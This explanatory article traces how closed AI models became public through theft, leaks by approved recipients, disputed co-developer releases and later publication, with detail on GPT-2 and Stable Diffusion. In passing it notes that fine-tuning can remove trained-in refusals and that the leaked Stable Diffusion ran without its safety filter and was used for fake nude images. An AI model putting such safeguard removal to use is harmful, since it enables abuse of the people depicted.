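# How Closed Generative AI Models Became Public Through Leaks, Unauthorised Releases and Later Publication

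## Closed models and the ways their weights become public

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. A fairly small number of companies and research groups train the large ones. Some publish their models for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own machines and sell access. Since 2019, several models that their makers meant to keep private have become public. Thieves took one, people with legitimate access passed on others, and sometimes the maker changed its mind and published the model a year or more later.

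### Weights and checkpoints

A generative AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which a company can keep private or release. The model turns an input into an output by multiplying and adding with these numbers billions of times. Training starts with random weights, runs examples through the model, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make its output slightly more accurate. After enough rounds, the weights hold whatever the model can do. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, described that image generator as "a binary blob of floating point numbers", a description that also fits other generative models.

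Engineers save the weights to disk at intervals during training, partly so that they do not lose weeks of work in a crash. Each saved file is called a checkpoint, and the version that a maker ships is also a checkpoint. CompVis, the research group that hosts the original Stable Diffusion files, published four checkpoints, numbered 1.1 to 1.4, and made the later ones by training further from an earlier one.

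Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as a few thousand drawings in one style or a set of questions with good answers. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly but can change the model's behaviour a lot. It takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in the original training, which someone with the weights doesn't have to repeat. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023), the paper on Meta's language model of that name, reports that training the largest version took about 21 days on 2,048 high-end graphics processors (GPUs), or roughly a million processor-hours.

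### Hosted, gated and open-weight models

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the ways of releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The differences that matter most in this history are those between a hosted service, a gated release and an open-weight release.

A closed model is one that people can use only through a hosted service, with the weights kept on the maker's servers. A user types a request into a website, or a program sends one through an interface called an API, and only the answer comes back. The maker can log requests, refuse some of them, block an account, or replace the model overnight. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through the API, but the maker keeps the resulting weights.

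In a gated release, the maker sends the weights only to applicants it has approved, usually researchers who have agreed to terms. Meta chose this approach for LLaMA in February 2023. Solaiman's paper, from the same month, called gating downloads "unreliable as a technical mechanism". Researchers share things within their own circles, and a company cannot see whether an approved user has sent the files to someone else. Solaiman still credited gating with making sharing harder. However, it keeps the weights private only if every recipient refrains from passing them on.

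An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. "Open source" normally also implies few restrictions on use, and many people would add access to the training code and data. Licences on open weights vary. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted that the Chinese company Moonshot AI calls its Kimi K3 model "open weight" rather than "open source". Its licence requires a separate agreement from anyone who runs a model-hosting business and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* reported that users may modify Grok 2.5, from Elon Musk's company xAI, but may not use it to train or improve other AI models. Such terms bind companies with something to lose, and the absence of any licence on a leaked model likewise deters large companies but hardly anyone else.

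### Why nobody can recall a released file

The weights file works without any contact with its maker, even on a computer with no internet connection, and every copy is identical to the original. When a company deletes its download page, it removes only one copy. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers share models, and GitHub, where they share code, can take down reposted copies, which stops many casual users from finding them. But anyone who saved the file can still upload it somewhere else.

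The maker of a hosted model can also fix dangerous answers for every user at once. A fix to a downloadable model reaches only the people who choose to install it, and people who prefer the faulty version won't. Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that the maker trained into the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on regulating open-weight models, argues that current rules fail to handle two facts: released weights cannot be recalled, and safeguards are easy to bypass. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says control over use is "effectively lost" once the weights are out.

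Leaked files can spread quickly. In March 2026 the AI company Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and promptly withdrew the package. *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users had already made more than 40,000 copies by then. The leaked files were ordinary program code, far smaller than a large model, and larger files take longer to copy.

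### The arithmetic of file size

The rule is simple multiplication:

file size ≈ number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is eight bits. Developers commonly store a weight in 4 bytes, which gives about seven significant digits, or in 2 bytes, which gives about three. Two bytes are usually enough for running a model.

Stable Diffusion 1.x has about 1.07 billion parameters. About 860 million are in the network that builds up the image (the U-Net), 123 million are in the part that processes the text prompt, and the rest are in a component that converts between pixels and a compressed form of the image. At 4 bytes each, 1.07 billion parameters take up about 4.3 GB. CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v-1-4-original* lists the file at 4.27 GB.

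The same rule holds for parts of a model. The software project ferrotorch, in *sd v1 5 unet*, counted 859,520,964 parameters in the U-Net of version 1.5. At four bytes each, they take up 3.44 GB, which is also the size of the U-Net file in CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4*, since the two versions share a design. CompVis also offers a larger checkpoint of 7.7 GB, which contains both the ordinary weights, a running average over the last stretch of training, and the unaveraged ones. Its size matches that of the ordinary 4.27 GB checkpoint plus a second U-Net, since 4.27 + 3.44 = 7.71 GB.

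LLaMA's largest version has 65.2 billion parameters, which take up about 130 GB at 2 bytes each. That is far more than the memory of a home graphics card, and in early 2023 it was more than the memory of most computers a hobbyist might own.

Quantisation changes this. It means storing each weight with fewer bits and accepting some rounding error. With 4 bits there are only sixteen possible values, so the usual trick is to take the weights in small blocks, store one scaling factor for each block, and round every weight in the block to the nearest of sixteen steps. Half a byte per weight would bring LLaMA's 130 GB down to about 33 GB. The scaling factors add something on top. llama.cpp's *quantize*, the documentation of a free program for running such models on ordinary computers, gives 38.5 GB for the 4-bit version, a little under a third of the original. (It lists the original at 120 GB rather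 than 130 because it counts in binary gigabytes, which are about 7 per cent larger.)

Quantisation causes only a small loss of quality. The developers of llama.cpp measured perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower is better. In an older set of their measurements, the perplexity of LLaMA's smallest version rose from 5.91 at 16 bits to 6.16 at 4 bits. That of the next size up, with 13 billion parameters, rose from 5.25 to 5.39. The larger model at 4 bits therefore predicted text better than the smaller one at 16 bits, and its file was about half the size (6.8 GB against 13 GB). Someone with a fixed amount of memory was nearly always better off running a larger quantised model than a smaller one at 16 bits.

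| Model | Parameters | Storage per weight | By the rule | Listed size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 1.07 billion | 4 bytes | 4.3 GB | 4.27 GB |
| LLaMA 65B | 65.2 billion | 2 bytes | 130 GB | 120 GB (binary) |
| LLaMA 65B, quantised | 65.2 billion | 4 bits | 33 GB | 38.5 GB |
| Grok 2.5 | 269.5 billion | 2 bytes | 539 GB | about 500 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | mostly 4 bits | 1.4 TB | 1.56 TB |

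The bottom two rows are models that their makers published on purpose, and they show how much model sizes have changed. xAI's *Grok 2*, the download page for the model that Musk calls Grok 2.5, lists 269.5 billion parameters. To run it, xAI asks for eight GPUs with more than 40 GB of memory each. Eight 40 GB cards hold only 320 GB, while the full weights take up more than 500 GB. The model fits because xAI's recommended settings round the weights to 8 bits on loading, which halves them to about 270 GB, or 34 GB per card.

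Kimi K3 has about ten times as many parameters as Grok 2.5, but its file is only three times as large. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company applied 4-bit rounding during the later stages of training so that the weights would adapt to it, then published them in that form. At 2 bytes each, the weights would fill 5.6 TB. The listed size of 1.56 TB is slightly more than the 1.4 TB expected at 4 bits each, partly because of the scaling factors and presumably because some parts of the model keep higher precision.

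These file sizes do little to prevent copying. Over a 100-megabit connection, Stable Diffusion takes about six minutes to download, LLaMA 65B about three hours and Kimi K3 about a day and a half. Running a model is harder and, as Solaiman noted of downloads in general, access to a file is not much use without the hardware for it. Many people can run a leaked image model that fits on a gaming card, but one that needs a rack of data-centre GPUs is available first to companies, universities and hosting services. Everyone else can use it only if one of those offers access or somebody shrinks the model.

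### Six routes out

The simplest way for a closed model's weights to become public is theft, in which an intruder gets into the company's systems and copies the files. This happened in October 2022 to the image model of NovelAI, a subscription service for AI-generated stories and pictures.

A closed model can become public without a break-in when a company gives the weights to an approved recipient, under a gated release or a contract, and that person or somebody close to them posts the files. LLaMA became public this way in March 2023. *Runaway LLaMA*, DeepLearning.AI's article on the leak, pointed out that bad actors would use the leaked weights while conscientious researchers would keep respecting Meta's terms.

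When several organisations build a model together, each may hold a full set of weights, and one may publish them while another would rather wait. Runway, one of the developers of Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5 in October 2022. Whether a release by one partner counts as a leak depends on who had the right to authorise it, and the partners may disagree about that.

Sometimes a maker officially releases a model and then withdraws it. Microsoft researchers released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and withdrew it soon afterwards, but others had already downloaded copies. They had permission to download it, so this case does not count as a leak.

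In later publication, a company deliberately releases the weights of a model it ran as a closed service, after replacing it with a better one. xAI did this with Grok 2.5 in August 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported that Musk described it as the company's top model of 2024.

Independent replication differs from the other routes because the original weights stay private. Outsiders read what the maker has published about its method, gather similar data, and train their own model, as two young researchers did in 2019 with GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI was then withholding. The new model has different weights and may be somewhat better or worse, which hardly matters to someone who only wants the capability. The difference in weights matters a lot for tracing a model's origin, because a provenance test, which checks statistically whether one model was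 made from another's weights, should find no link between the two.

If a leak is publication by someone who had no permission, only theft and release by an approved recipient clearly qualify, while release by a co-developer is disputed. Better server security might help a company keep a thief from taking its closed model, but it would not stop a researcher with approved access from forwarding the file. Neither security nor careful vetting prevents replication, and the company's only defence there is to publish less about how it made the model.

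### Leaks of code and misuse of accounts

News coverage often uses "leak" and "theft" for events that did not involve model weights, such as the Claude Code incident. Fortune (2026) reported that around 500,000 lines of code in roughly 1,900 files were exposed, but not the weights of Claude, the model behind the tool. Claude Code is a program that runs on a customer's computer and sends requests to the model on Anthropic's side. A competitor who read the code could learn how Anthropic builds such a tool and what features it was planning, but would still need an account to use Claude.

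LLaMA was the reverse case. Meta published the code for running the model and restricted access only to the weights. Writing replacement code is manageable for a programmer who has the weights, and the volunteers behind llama.cpp did so. Replacing the weights would mean training a model from scratch, which took roughly a million processor-hours for LLaMA.

Unauthorised use of a service is different from a leak of a model's weights. In 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities, against its terms. *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in the OECD's international register of AI incidents, calls this "model theft" in its headline. If the accusation is right, the firms collected a great many of Claude's answers, which are useful for training another model, but did not get a file that runs as Claude. Anthropic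 can stop the collection by closing the accounts and tightening its checks on new ones, at least until the firms find another way in.

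## How GPT-2 was withheld, replicated and released in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full model. GPT-2 writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Its output was unusually fluent for the time, although it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months, and no leak of the weights is known from that period. Students at two universities tried to rebuild it from the published description, and one team put its copy online before OpenAI released the original.

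### OpenAI's reasons and the four releases

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as uses that worried the company. People could already write all of this by hand, but OpenAI was concerned that a program would make it much cheaper, and so make larger campaigns affordable. It therefore published a technical paper, a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it, but withheld the training data, the training code and the larger versions. A few news outlets tried a demo, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

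The February post included no timetable for release. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it began using the term "staged release" for publishing increasingly large versions, with time in between to study each one. The parameter counts below come from the company's final report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). OpenAI had at first given slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions, which appear in older articles as 117, 345 and 762 million.

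| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | not tested |
| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

OpenAI released the full model last, on 5 November. It takes up about 6 GB at 4 bytes per weight, so a single good graphics card could hold it.

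Meanwhile, OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the larger versions, under a non-commercial agreement or through an interface that returned only text. Solaiman and colleagues pointed out that each extra partner raised the risk of a premature release through a hack or leak. The risk was small with four partners, but a scheme serving hundreds of researchers would have been much harder to secure.

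### What OpenAI measured between releases

Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from the New York Times. A person had picked the better samples to imitate a disinformation operation, so the result doesn't apply to typical output.

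Kreps and McCain then ran a larger survey without selecting the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger versions, all from the first sentence of a Times article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A script removed stray advertisements from the stories. For each version, 200 people recruited online read one story apiece and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. The scores in the table are the sum of the three ratings, rescaled to run from 1 to 10. Scores differed clearly between the versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters, but the difference between the 774 million version and the full model was too small to be statistically significant.

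In terms of the original four-point ratings, the averages rose from about 2.7 to just under 3. Kreps and McCain gave no score for a genuine article on this scale, so the survey compares the versions with each other and cannot tell how close any of them came to the Times. Readers were forgiving, though. Many noticed mistakes and still found the story plausible, and none of them suggested that a machine had written it. (One did object to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought two long nuclear wars.)

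OpenAI said in November that it was more inclined to release the full model because its output was only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. This reasoning is reasonable for one release but weak as a general rule, because a company that compares each model only with its last release could end up releasing a model of any size, provided the steps are small enough.

Text from the largest GPT-2 model was harder to detect than text from the smallest. OpenAI's simplest detector, which used single words and pairs of words, correctly distinguished human from machine text 88 per cent of the time for the smallest model and 74 per cent for the largest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A better detector, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning an existing language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95 per cent on the largest model's output.

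Even 95 per cent accuracy is poor for policing a website. Suppose one post in a hundred is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5 per cent of each kind. Out of 10,000 posts, it flags 95 of the 100 machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six are false. OpenAI said in August that a working system would probably need accuracy of 99.9 per cent or more, and in November it advised combining the detector with human judgement and data about the accounts involved.

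OpenAI's staff also monitored public forums with a history of spreading disinformation. They found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, mostly after the February publicity, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. These people seemed to know little about machine learning. Governments and competent criminal groups are unlikely to plan their work on open forums, and Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not see such groups. They did know of several governments that had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

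Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it on four sets of extremist writing, and the resulting models produced propaganda that mostly matched the ideology and vocabulary of the writing they were trained on.

### Leahy's copy and OpenGPT-2

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, made the first well-known attempt to copy the full model. By his account in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he spent around 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google provided the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, for free through a programme for researchers. In June 2019 Leahy announced he would publish his 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to.

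Leahy's copy turned out to be much worse than GPT-2. His first measurements were unreliable because he had let test material get into his training data. OpenAI helped him measure the model properly, and he published the results in *Addendum*. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, its perplexity was 43.8, compared with 18.7 for GPT-2 (lower is better). On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, it was 109, compared with 8.6. Leahy thought his model wrote worse text than even the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used the same number of parameters and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but OpenAI's paper left out many details of the training, and some of his guesses were wrong.

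Leahy then decided not to publish his model, partly because of its poor quality. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a forum post named after his essay on the decision, quotes his main argument that someone will eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers need to be used to respecting each other's safety concerns. He also worried that somebody could save computing time by continuing the training from his weights.

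Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 in August 2019. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, says that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had built to study fake news, to train the way OpenAI's paper described. They kept most of Grover's settings. To split text into the pieces that the model reads, they used the encoder that OpenAI had published with the small versions of GPT-2.

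The training data took more work, since OpenAI had not released its own. But OpenAI had explained that its data came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 points. Gokaslan and Cohen extracted such links from a public archive of Reddit and downloaded the pages. They left out Wikipedia, which many tests use, and removed non-English text, near-duplicates and very short documents. The paper gave few details of how OpenAI had cleaned its text, so they had to guess. They tried to get answers from GPT-2's developers but failed.

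Training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again donated the computing. Gokaslan and colleagues reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. These were their own measurements, but OpenAI also described the result as "a similar model to GPT-2". The team released both the weights and the dataset, which they called OpenWebText. The dataset has stayed in use longer than the model, and by 2025 it had more than 4 million downloads, according to Brook (2025) in *AI’s Robin Hood*.

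OpenAI released the original more than two months later. It said that it was finishing the staged release as planned, as a test case for other developers, and that others had released larger language models since August. It did not cite the Brown copy as a reason, but it conceded in the November announcement that "motivated actors can replicate language models without model release". Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once the method had been described and the smaller models were public.

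### The dispute over buying time

Many researchers thought this made the staged release pointless. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chip company Nvidia, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that a staged release had not been particularly useful for work that was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown copy as evidence that a malicious group with enough skill and computing power could have done the same before anyone had prepared defences.

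OpenAI had never claimed that it could keep the capability to itself. It said in its February post that some researchers could reproduce the results, and that withholding the model would limit how many did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, describes the aim as time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The critics were right that withholding the model could only delay others, but that doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile.

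No full-size copy of GPT-2 was public for about six months. The difficulty of replicating the model explains only part of that delay. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. Some developers, including Grover's, deliberately staged their own releases. The delay therefore depended heavily on other people choosing to hold back, and it ended when two students published a full-size copy. It also offered no protection against anyone who built a copy in secret.

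Cohen argued that the delay did harm, because large language models were the best tools for detecting their own output and withholding them slowed work on defences. OpenAI's results count against this, since the RoBERTa detector worked better than one built from a GPT-2 of the same size. Training the detector required a lot of GPT-2 text, but OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples from each version in May. Researchers could therefore work on detection without the full model's weights, but only partners could study how it behaved after fine-tuning.

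The surveys, the detector and the extremism study all date from those nine months. Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years, so the delay was at least of the right order of magnitude. But the studies mostly gave OpenAI reasons to go ahead with the release, and nobody can tell whether earlier publication would have caused any harm.

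OpenAI later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, who had helped to plan the release and had since left the company, objected in March 2025 that no part of the decision depended on that expectation. Nolan reported that Brundage described it as an early case of the gradual deployment OpenAI now favours, and that he feared the new account would make caution look foolish unless someone could prove imminent danger. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019, comparing the decision to a trade in which an investor is right about what will happen but wrong about when.

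How long a company can delay copies by withholding a model depends largely on what a copy costs to make, and for a model of a given size that cost falls quickly. By May 2024, a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*). GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, was more than a hundred times the size of the full GPT-2 and took much longer to match. Connor Leahy co-founded the research group EleutherAI that July to replicate it (Wikipedia, *Connor Leahy*), but an open-weight model of the same size, BLOOM, arrived only in July 2022. Imitators of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E needed about six months in 2021 to produce a small and much cruder version. Its successor, DALL-E 2, was announced in April 2022 and had a serious open rival, Stable Diffusion, within five months.

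## Stable Diffusion's early leak, public release and disputed version 1.5

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that became DALL-E 2's open rival, leaked in August 2022, days before its makers published it. It is a diffusion model, which starts with an image of random noise and removes the noise in steps, guided by the user's written prompt. Several organisations had worked on it, and by October two of them disagreed about who could publish the next version. Runway, an American company, released version 1.5 while Stability AI, a British one, was still holding it back. Stability asked Hugging Face to take the model down, calling it a leak, then dropped the request.

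### The leak and the public release

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022, initially releasing it only to researchers. The company promised a public release "soon" in its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. Just over a thousand researchers received access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). By comparison, OpenAI had shared the larger versions of GPT-2 with only four institutions. More than 10,000 other people were testing Stable Diffusion as a hosted service.

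Within about a week, somebody posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board with little moderation. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates the leak to 17 August, but it relies on a single news article, so the exact day is uncertain. Emad Mostaque, Stability's chief executive, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article quoted in Mind Matters' *New Text-to-Art Image Generator Easier to Misuse, Critics Say*. In October, he told users, "Our model weights, when we released it for academia, were leaked," according to the transcript in imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*. The source was therefore probably an approved researcher or someone close to one, though Mostaque did not name anybody. Stability later gave another model, SDXL 0.9, to researchers first, and that leaked too.

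The public release followed on 22 August. CompVis, the university group behind the research, posted versions 1.1 to 1.4 for anyone to download. Stability opened a test version of DreamStudio, a website where people could use the model without downloading it. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, High Court judge Smith (2025) later cited Stability's own mid-October figures of more than 200,000 model downloads and 1.5 million DreamStudio users. Nobody seems to have counted downloads of the leaked copy.

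### What the leak pre-empted

If the 17 August date is right, 4chan users had the leaked model five days before the public release. Their file was presumably version 1.3, which Stability AI had given to researchers. Version 1.4, which the company recommended to the public, had only "a few extra training steps", according to its *Stable Diffusion Public Release*. CompVis published 1.3 alongside 1.4, so within a week of the leak anyone could legally download the leaked version.

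Before the public release, Stability had also developed a safety filter, a separate program that checks each finished picture and blocks those it classes as undesirable. Because the filter isn't part of the weights, people who ran the leaked copy with other software did not have it. Users of the official package could adjust the filter, and TechCrunch reported that they could also turn it off. Stability had planned to give downloaders this freedom. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported before the release that DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts, and that the downloadable model would not.

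On 8 August, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, had warned in a group chat that someone could take the open model without the safeguards, generate "horrible things" and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. He suggested giving the research model a different name from Stability's filtered service, but the makers used the same name for both.

People who took the leaked file also bypassed the licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, dated 22 August. It allows commercial use but forbids certain harmful uses, and anyone who passes the model on must include the licence. In a chat from 26 July that Smith quotes, Mostaque had written that the two lead developers would like to use Apache, a common software licence that doesn't restrict what people use the software for. Neither licence was likely to stop someone making fake nudes on a home computer.

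There is no sign that the leak brought the public release forward. Stability released the model to the public only twelve days after releasing it to researchers, whereas GPT-2's first and last releases were nine months apart. OpenAI's partners could not have run their surveys and misuse studies in twelve days, so Stability's schedule had already left no time for such work before the leak.

### Who made Stable Diffusion

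The method came from CompVis, a research group led by Björn Ommer that moved from Heidelberg University to Ludwig Maximilian University (LMU) in Munich. In December 2021 the group published a paper on "latent diffusion", which removes noise from a compressed form of the image instead of the pixels. This takes much less computing, which is why Stable Diffusion runs on a gaming graphics card. The paper's authors included Robin Rombach of CompVis and Patrick Esser of Runway. The group put the code and weights of its own early model online a day after the paper.

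Stability later paid for a larger training run. Mostaque agreed to let Rombach and a colleague use Stability's cluster of processors at Amazon. He later put the training at 150,000 processor-hours, which would cost $600,000 at the Amazon price he quoted. The images came from LAION, a German non-profit that publishes huge lists of links to captioned pictures. Stability's announcement said that Esser and Rombach had led the work, and also credited its own staff and the research group EleutherAI.

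Later accounts gave Stability less credit. Ommer told Forbes in 2023 that the company had "jumped on this wagon only later on", a remark that PetaPixel's *So Many Things Don’t Add Up* (2023) repeats. Mostaque replied that Stability had repeatedly described itself in public as a collaborator. In private messages before the launch, however, he asked an investment firm in June 2022 to support "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was now part of "team stability".

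The licence for versions 1.1 to 1.4 names the copyright owners as "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", with no mention of Stability. This became important when Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability in London over the use of its pictures. Part of Getty's case depended on Stability being responsible for downloads from the CompVis pages. Stability denied responsibility, and Smith agreed in November 2025. She found that Stability had funded the model, taken some part in its development and publicised the launch, but that CompVis had published the weights. Her finding concerns who released the model, which is a separate question from who owns it. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists an appeal as pending.

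Control of Stable Diffusion was still passing from CompVis to Stability when the dispute over version 1.5 began. Brooks (2023), testifying to the US Senate on behalf of Stability, said the company "took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion" in 2022 but did not give a month. Mostaque said in October 2022 that the handover was nearly complete and that lawyers were still working on it. Rombach joined Stability as an employee that autumn, but Esser was still at Runway.

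### Runway's release of version 1.5

Users had been waiting for version 1.5 for weeks. Mostaque told them in October that it "isn't that big an improvement over 1.4". He said it was delayed because the developers wanted more time to deal with what he called edge cases of danger, the legal work on the handover was unfinished, and he was worried about politicians. On 22 September Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California, had asked the National Security Advisor and the White House science office to restrict access to models of this kind, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) recounts.

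In the same session, a user asked what would stop Stability from closing its models once they were good enough, as OpenAI had. Mostaque answered that the developers' contracts allowed them to release any model they worked on, "so legally, we can't stop them."

Runway then published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page, and Stability asked for its removal. Julien-c, a Hugging Face employee, opened a public thread titled *Legal issue(s)* to say that Stability was calling the model "a leak of their IP" (intellectual property). Hugging Face marked the page as disputed but left the files up while it waited for a formal legal request. It said it did not know what agreements, if any, the two companies had, and asked both to explain themselves in public.

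Runway's chief executive replied in the thread that the model continued Esser and Rombach's research, that it carried the same open licence and that there had been "no breach of IP". He also thanked Stability for its "compute donation to retrain the original model", implying that the company had no claim on the result. Stability's lawyers withdrew the request, and Hugging Face closed the thread.

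Hugging Face's notice gave no reason for the withdrawal. One commenter guessed that Stability had misunderstood the licence or mistaken the file for a different model then running on DreamStudio. Bad publicity alone may have prompted it, since most users in the thread sided with Runway. No court has ruled on the dispute. Getty dropped version 1.5 from its case, and Smith mentions it only in passing, as an "unofficial" version.

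Version 1.5 was a leak only if Runway needed Stability's permission to publish it, which seems doubtful. Runway employed one of the two people named as copyright owners of the earlier versions, and paying for someone's computing does not normally mean owning the result. Stability would have needed a contract that made it the owner, or a promise from Runway to wait. A few commenters assumed Runway had made such a promise but offered no evidence.

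Stability published version 2.0 on its own pages on 24 November and was named among the copyright owners. It had trained this version from scratch on data filtered to remove sexual images. Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that nude and celebrity pictures were now harder to make and that the change was controversial. People could still use copies of 1.4 and 1.5, which the new filtering did not affect. A year later Stability offered a version 1.6 only through its own service and did not publish the weights.

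### The licence argument

One commenter in the Hugging Face thread went further than Runway and argued that nobody can steal or leak a model based on Stable Diffusion, because the licence lets everyone share it. The argument relies on a clause that allows anyone who receives the model to distribute copies of "the Model or Derivatives of the Model", and on a definition of derivatives broad enough to include any model that starts from the original's weights.

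Version 1.5 fits that definition. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its developers started from the weights of version 1.2 and trained them for another 595,000 steps. CompVis had published 1.2 under the open licence in August. The commenter concluded that anyone was free to share 1.5, whatever Stability wanted.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because people can license only the rights they hold. The owners of version 1.2 can promise not to object when someone shares a model made from it, but that promise doesn't cover whatever rights belong to the person who did the further training. Suppose a games studio fine-tunes version 1.4 on its own unpublished drawings. The licence allows the studio to publish the new model but does not require it to. If an employee posts the file without permission, the licence on 1.4 is no defence against the studio's claims, which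 might rest on confidentiality or the employment contract rather than copyright.

Copyleft software licences require people who distribute a modified program to share it on the same terms, but this usually doesn't apply to modified versions that their makers never distribute. Stability described OpenRAIL-M as "permissive" and stressed that the licence and its rules on use must accompany every copy. The commenter also applied the argument to a model that NovelAI had built on Stable Diffusion and that thieves had just taken. The argument is even weaker in that case, because a licence to share a model doesn't give anyone the right to break into a server to take it.

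Copyright may not protect model weights, because a computer produces the numbers and no person chooses them. If so, Stability had little to enforce against people who downloaded version 1.5. But the same would be true of any model, including those not built from Stable Diffusion.

### Runway's withdrawal and the remaining copies

Runway deleted its page on 29 August 2024, after almost two years. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of models and code that it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests another reason. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION's dataset contained links to images of child sexual abuse, and identified an older version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. The page disappeared days after David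 Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, asked Runway why the model was still available.

According to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), a Stability spokesperson emphasised that the company had neither released nor maintained version 1.5. But in October 2022, Stability had called the model its own leaked property.

The model remained easy to get after the deletion. Civitai, a site where users share image models, still offered a copy, and by 7 September a community copy was on Hugging Face itself. Hugging Face had counted more than 6 million downloads in the month before the deletion. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) reports over 3 million downloads a month of the 1.5 base model some time after Runway had left. In November 2025 Hugging Face showed 2.36 million for the community copy. These counts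 include automatic downloads by software, so the number of people is much smaller. They suggest that downloads from Hugging Face fell by half or more, although newer models may account for part of the drop.

Other users posted copies, including an archive labelled Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5*. In the forum thread started by aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, a user complained in 2025 that Runway's page returned an error, and another user pointed to the community copy, saying it had the same content.

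### Deepfakes

The first recorded misuse of Stable Diffusion was on 4chan, where users made fake nude pictures of celebrities. TechCrunch found several threads of them by 24 August 2022, but gave no count. Some of the pictures may have been made with the official version, released on 22 August. At most, the leak enabled those made in the few days before then.

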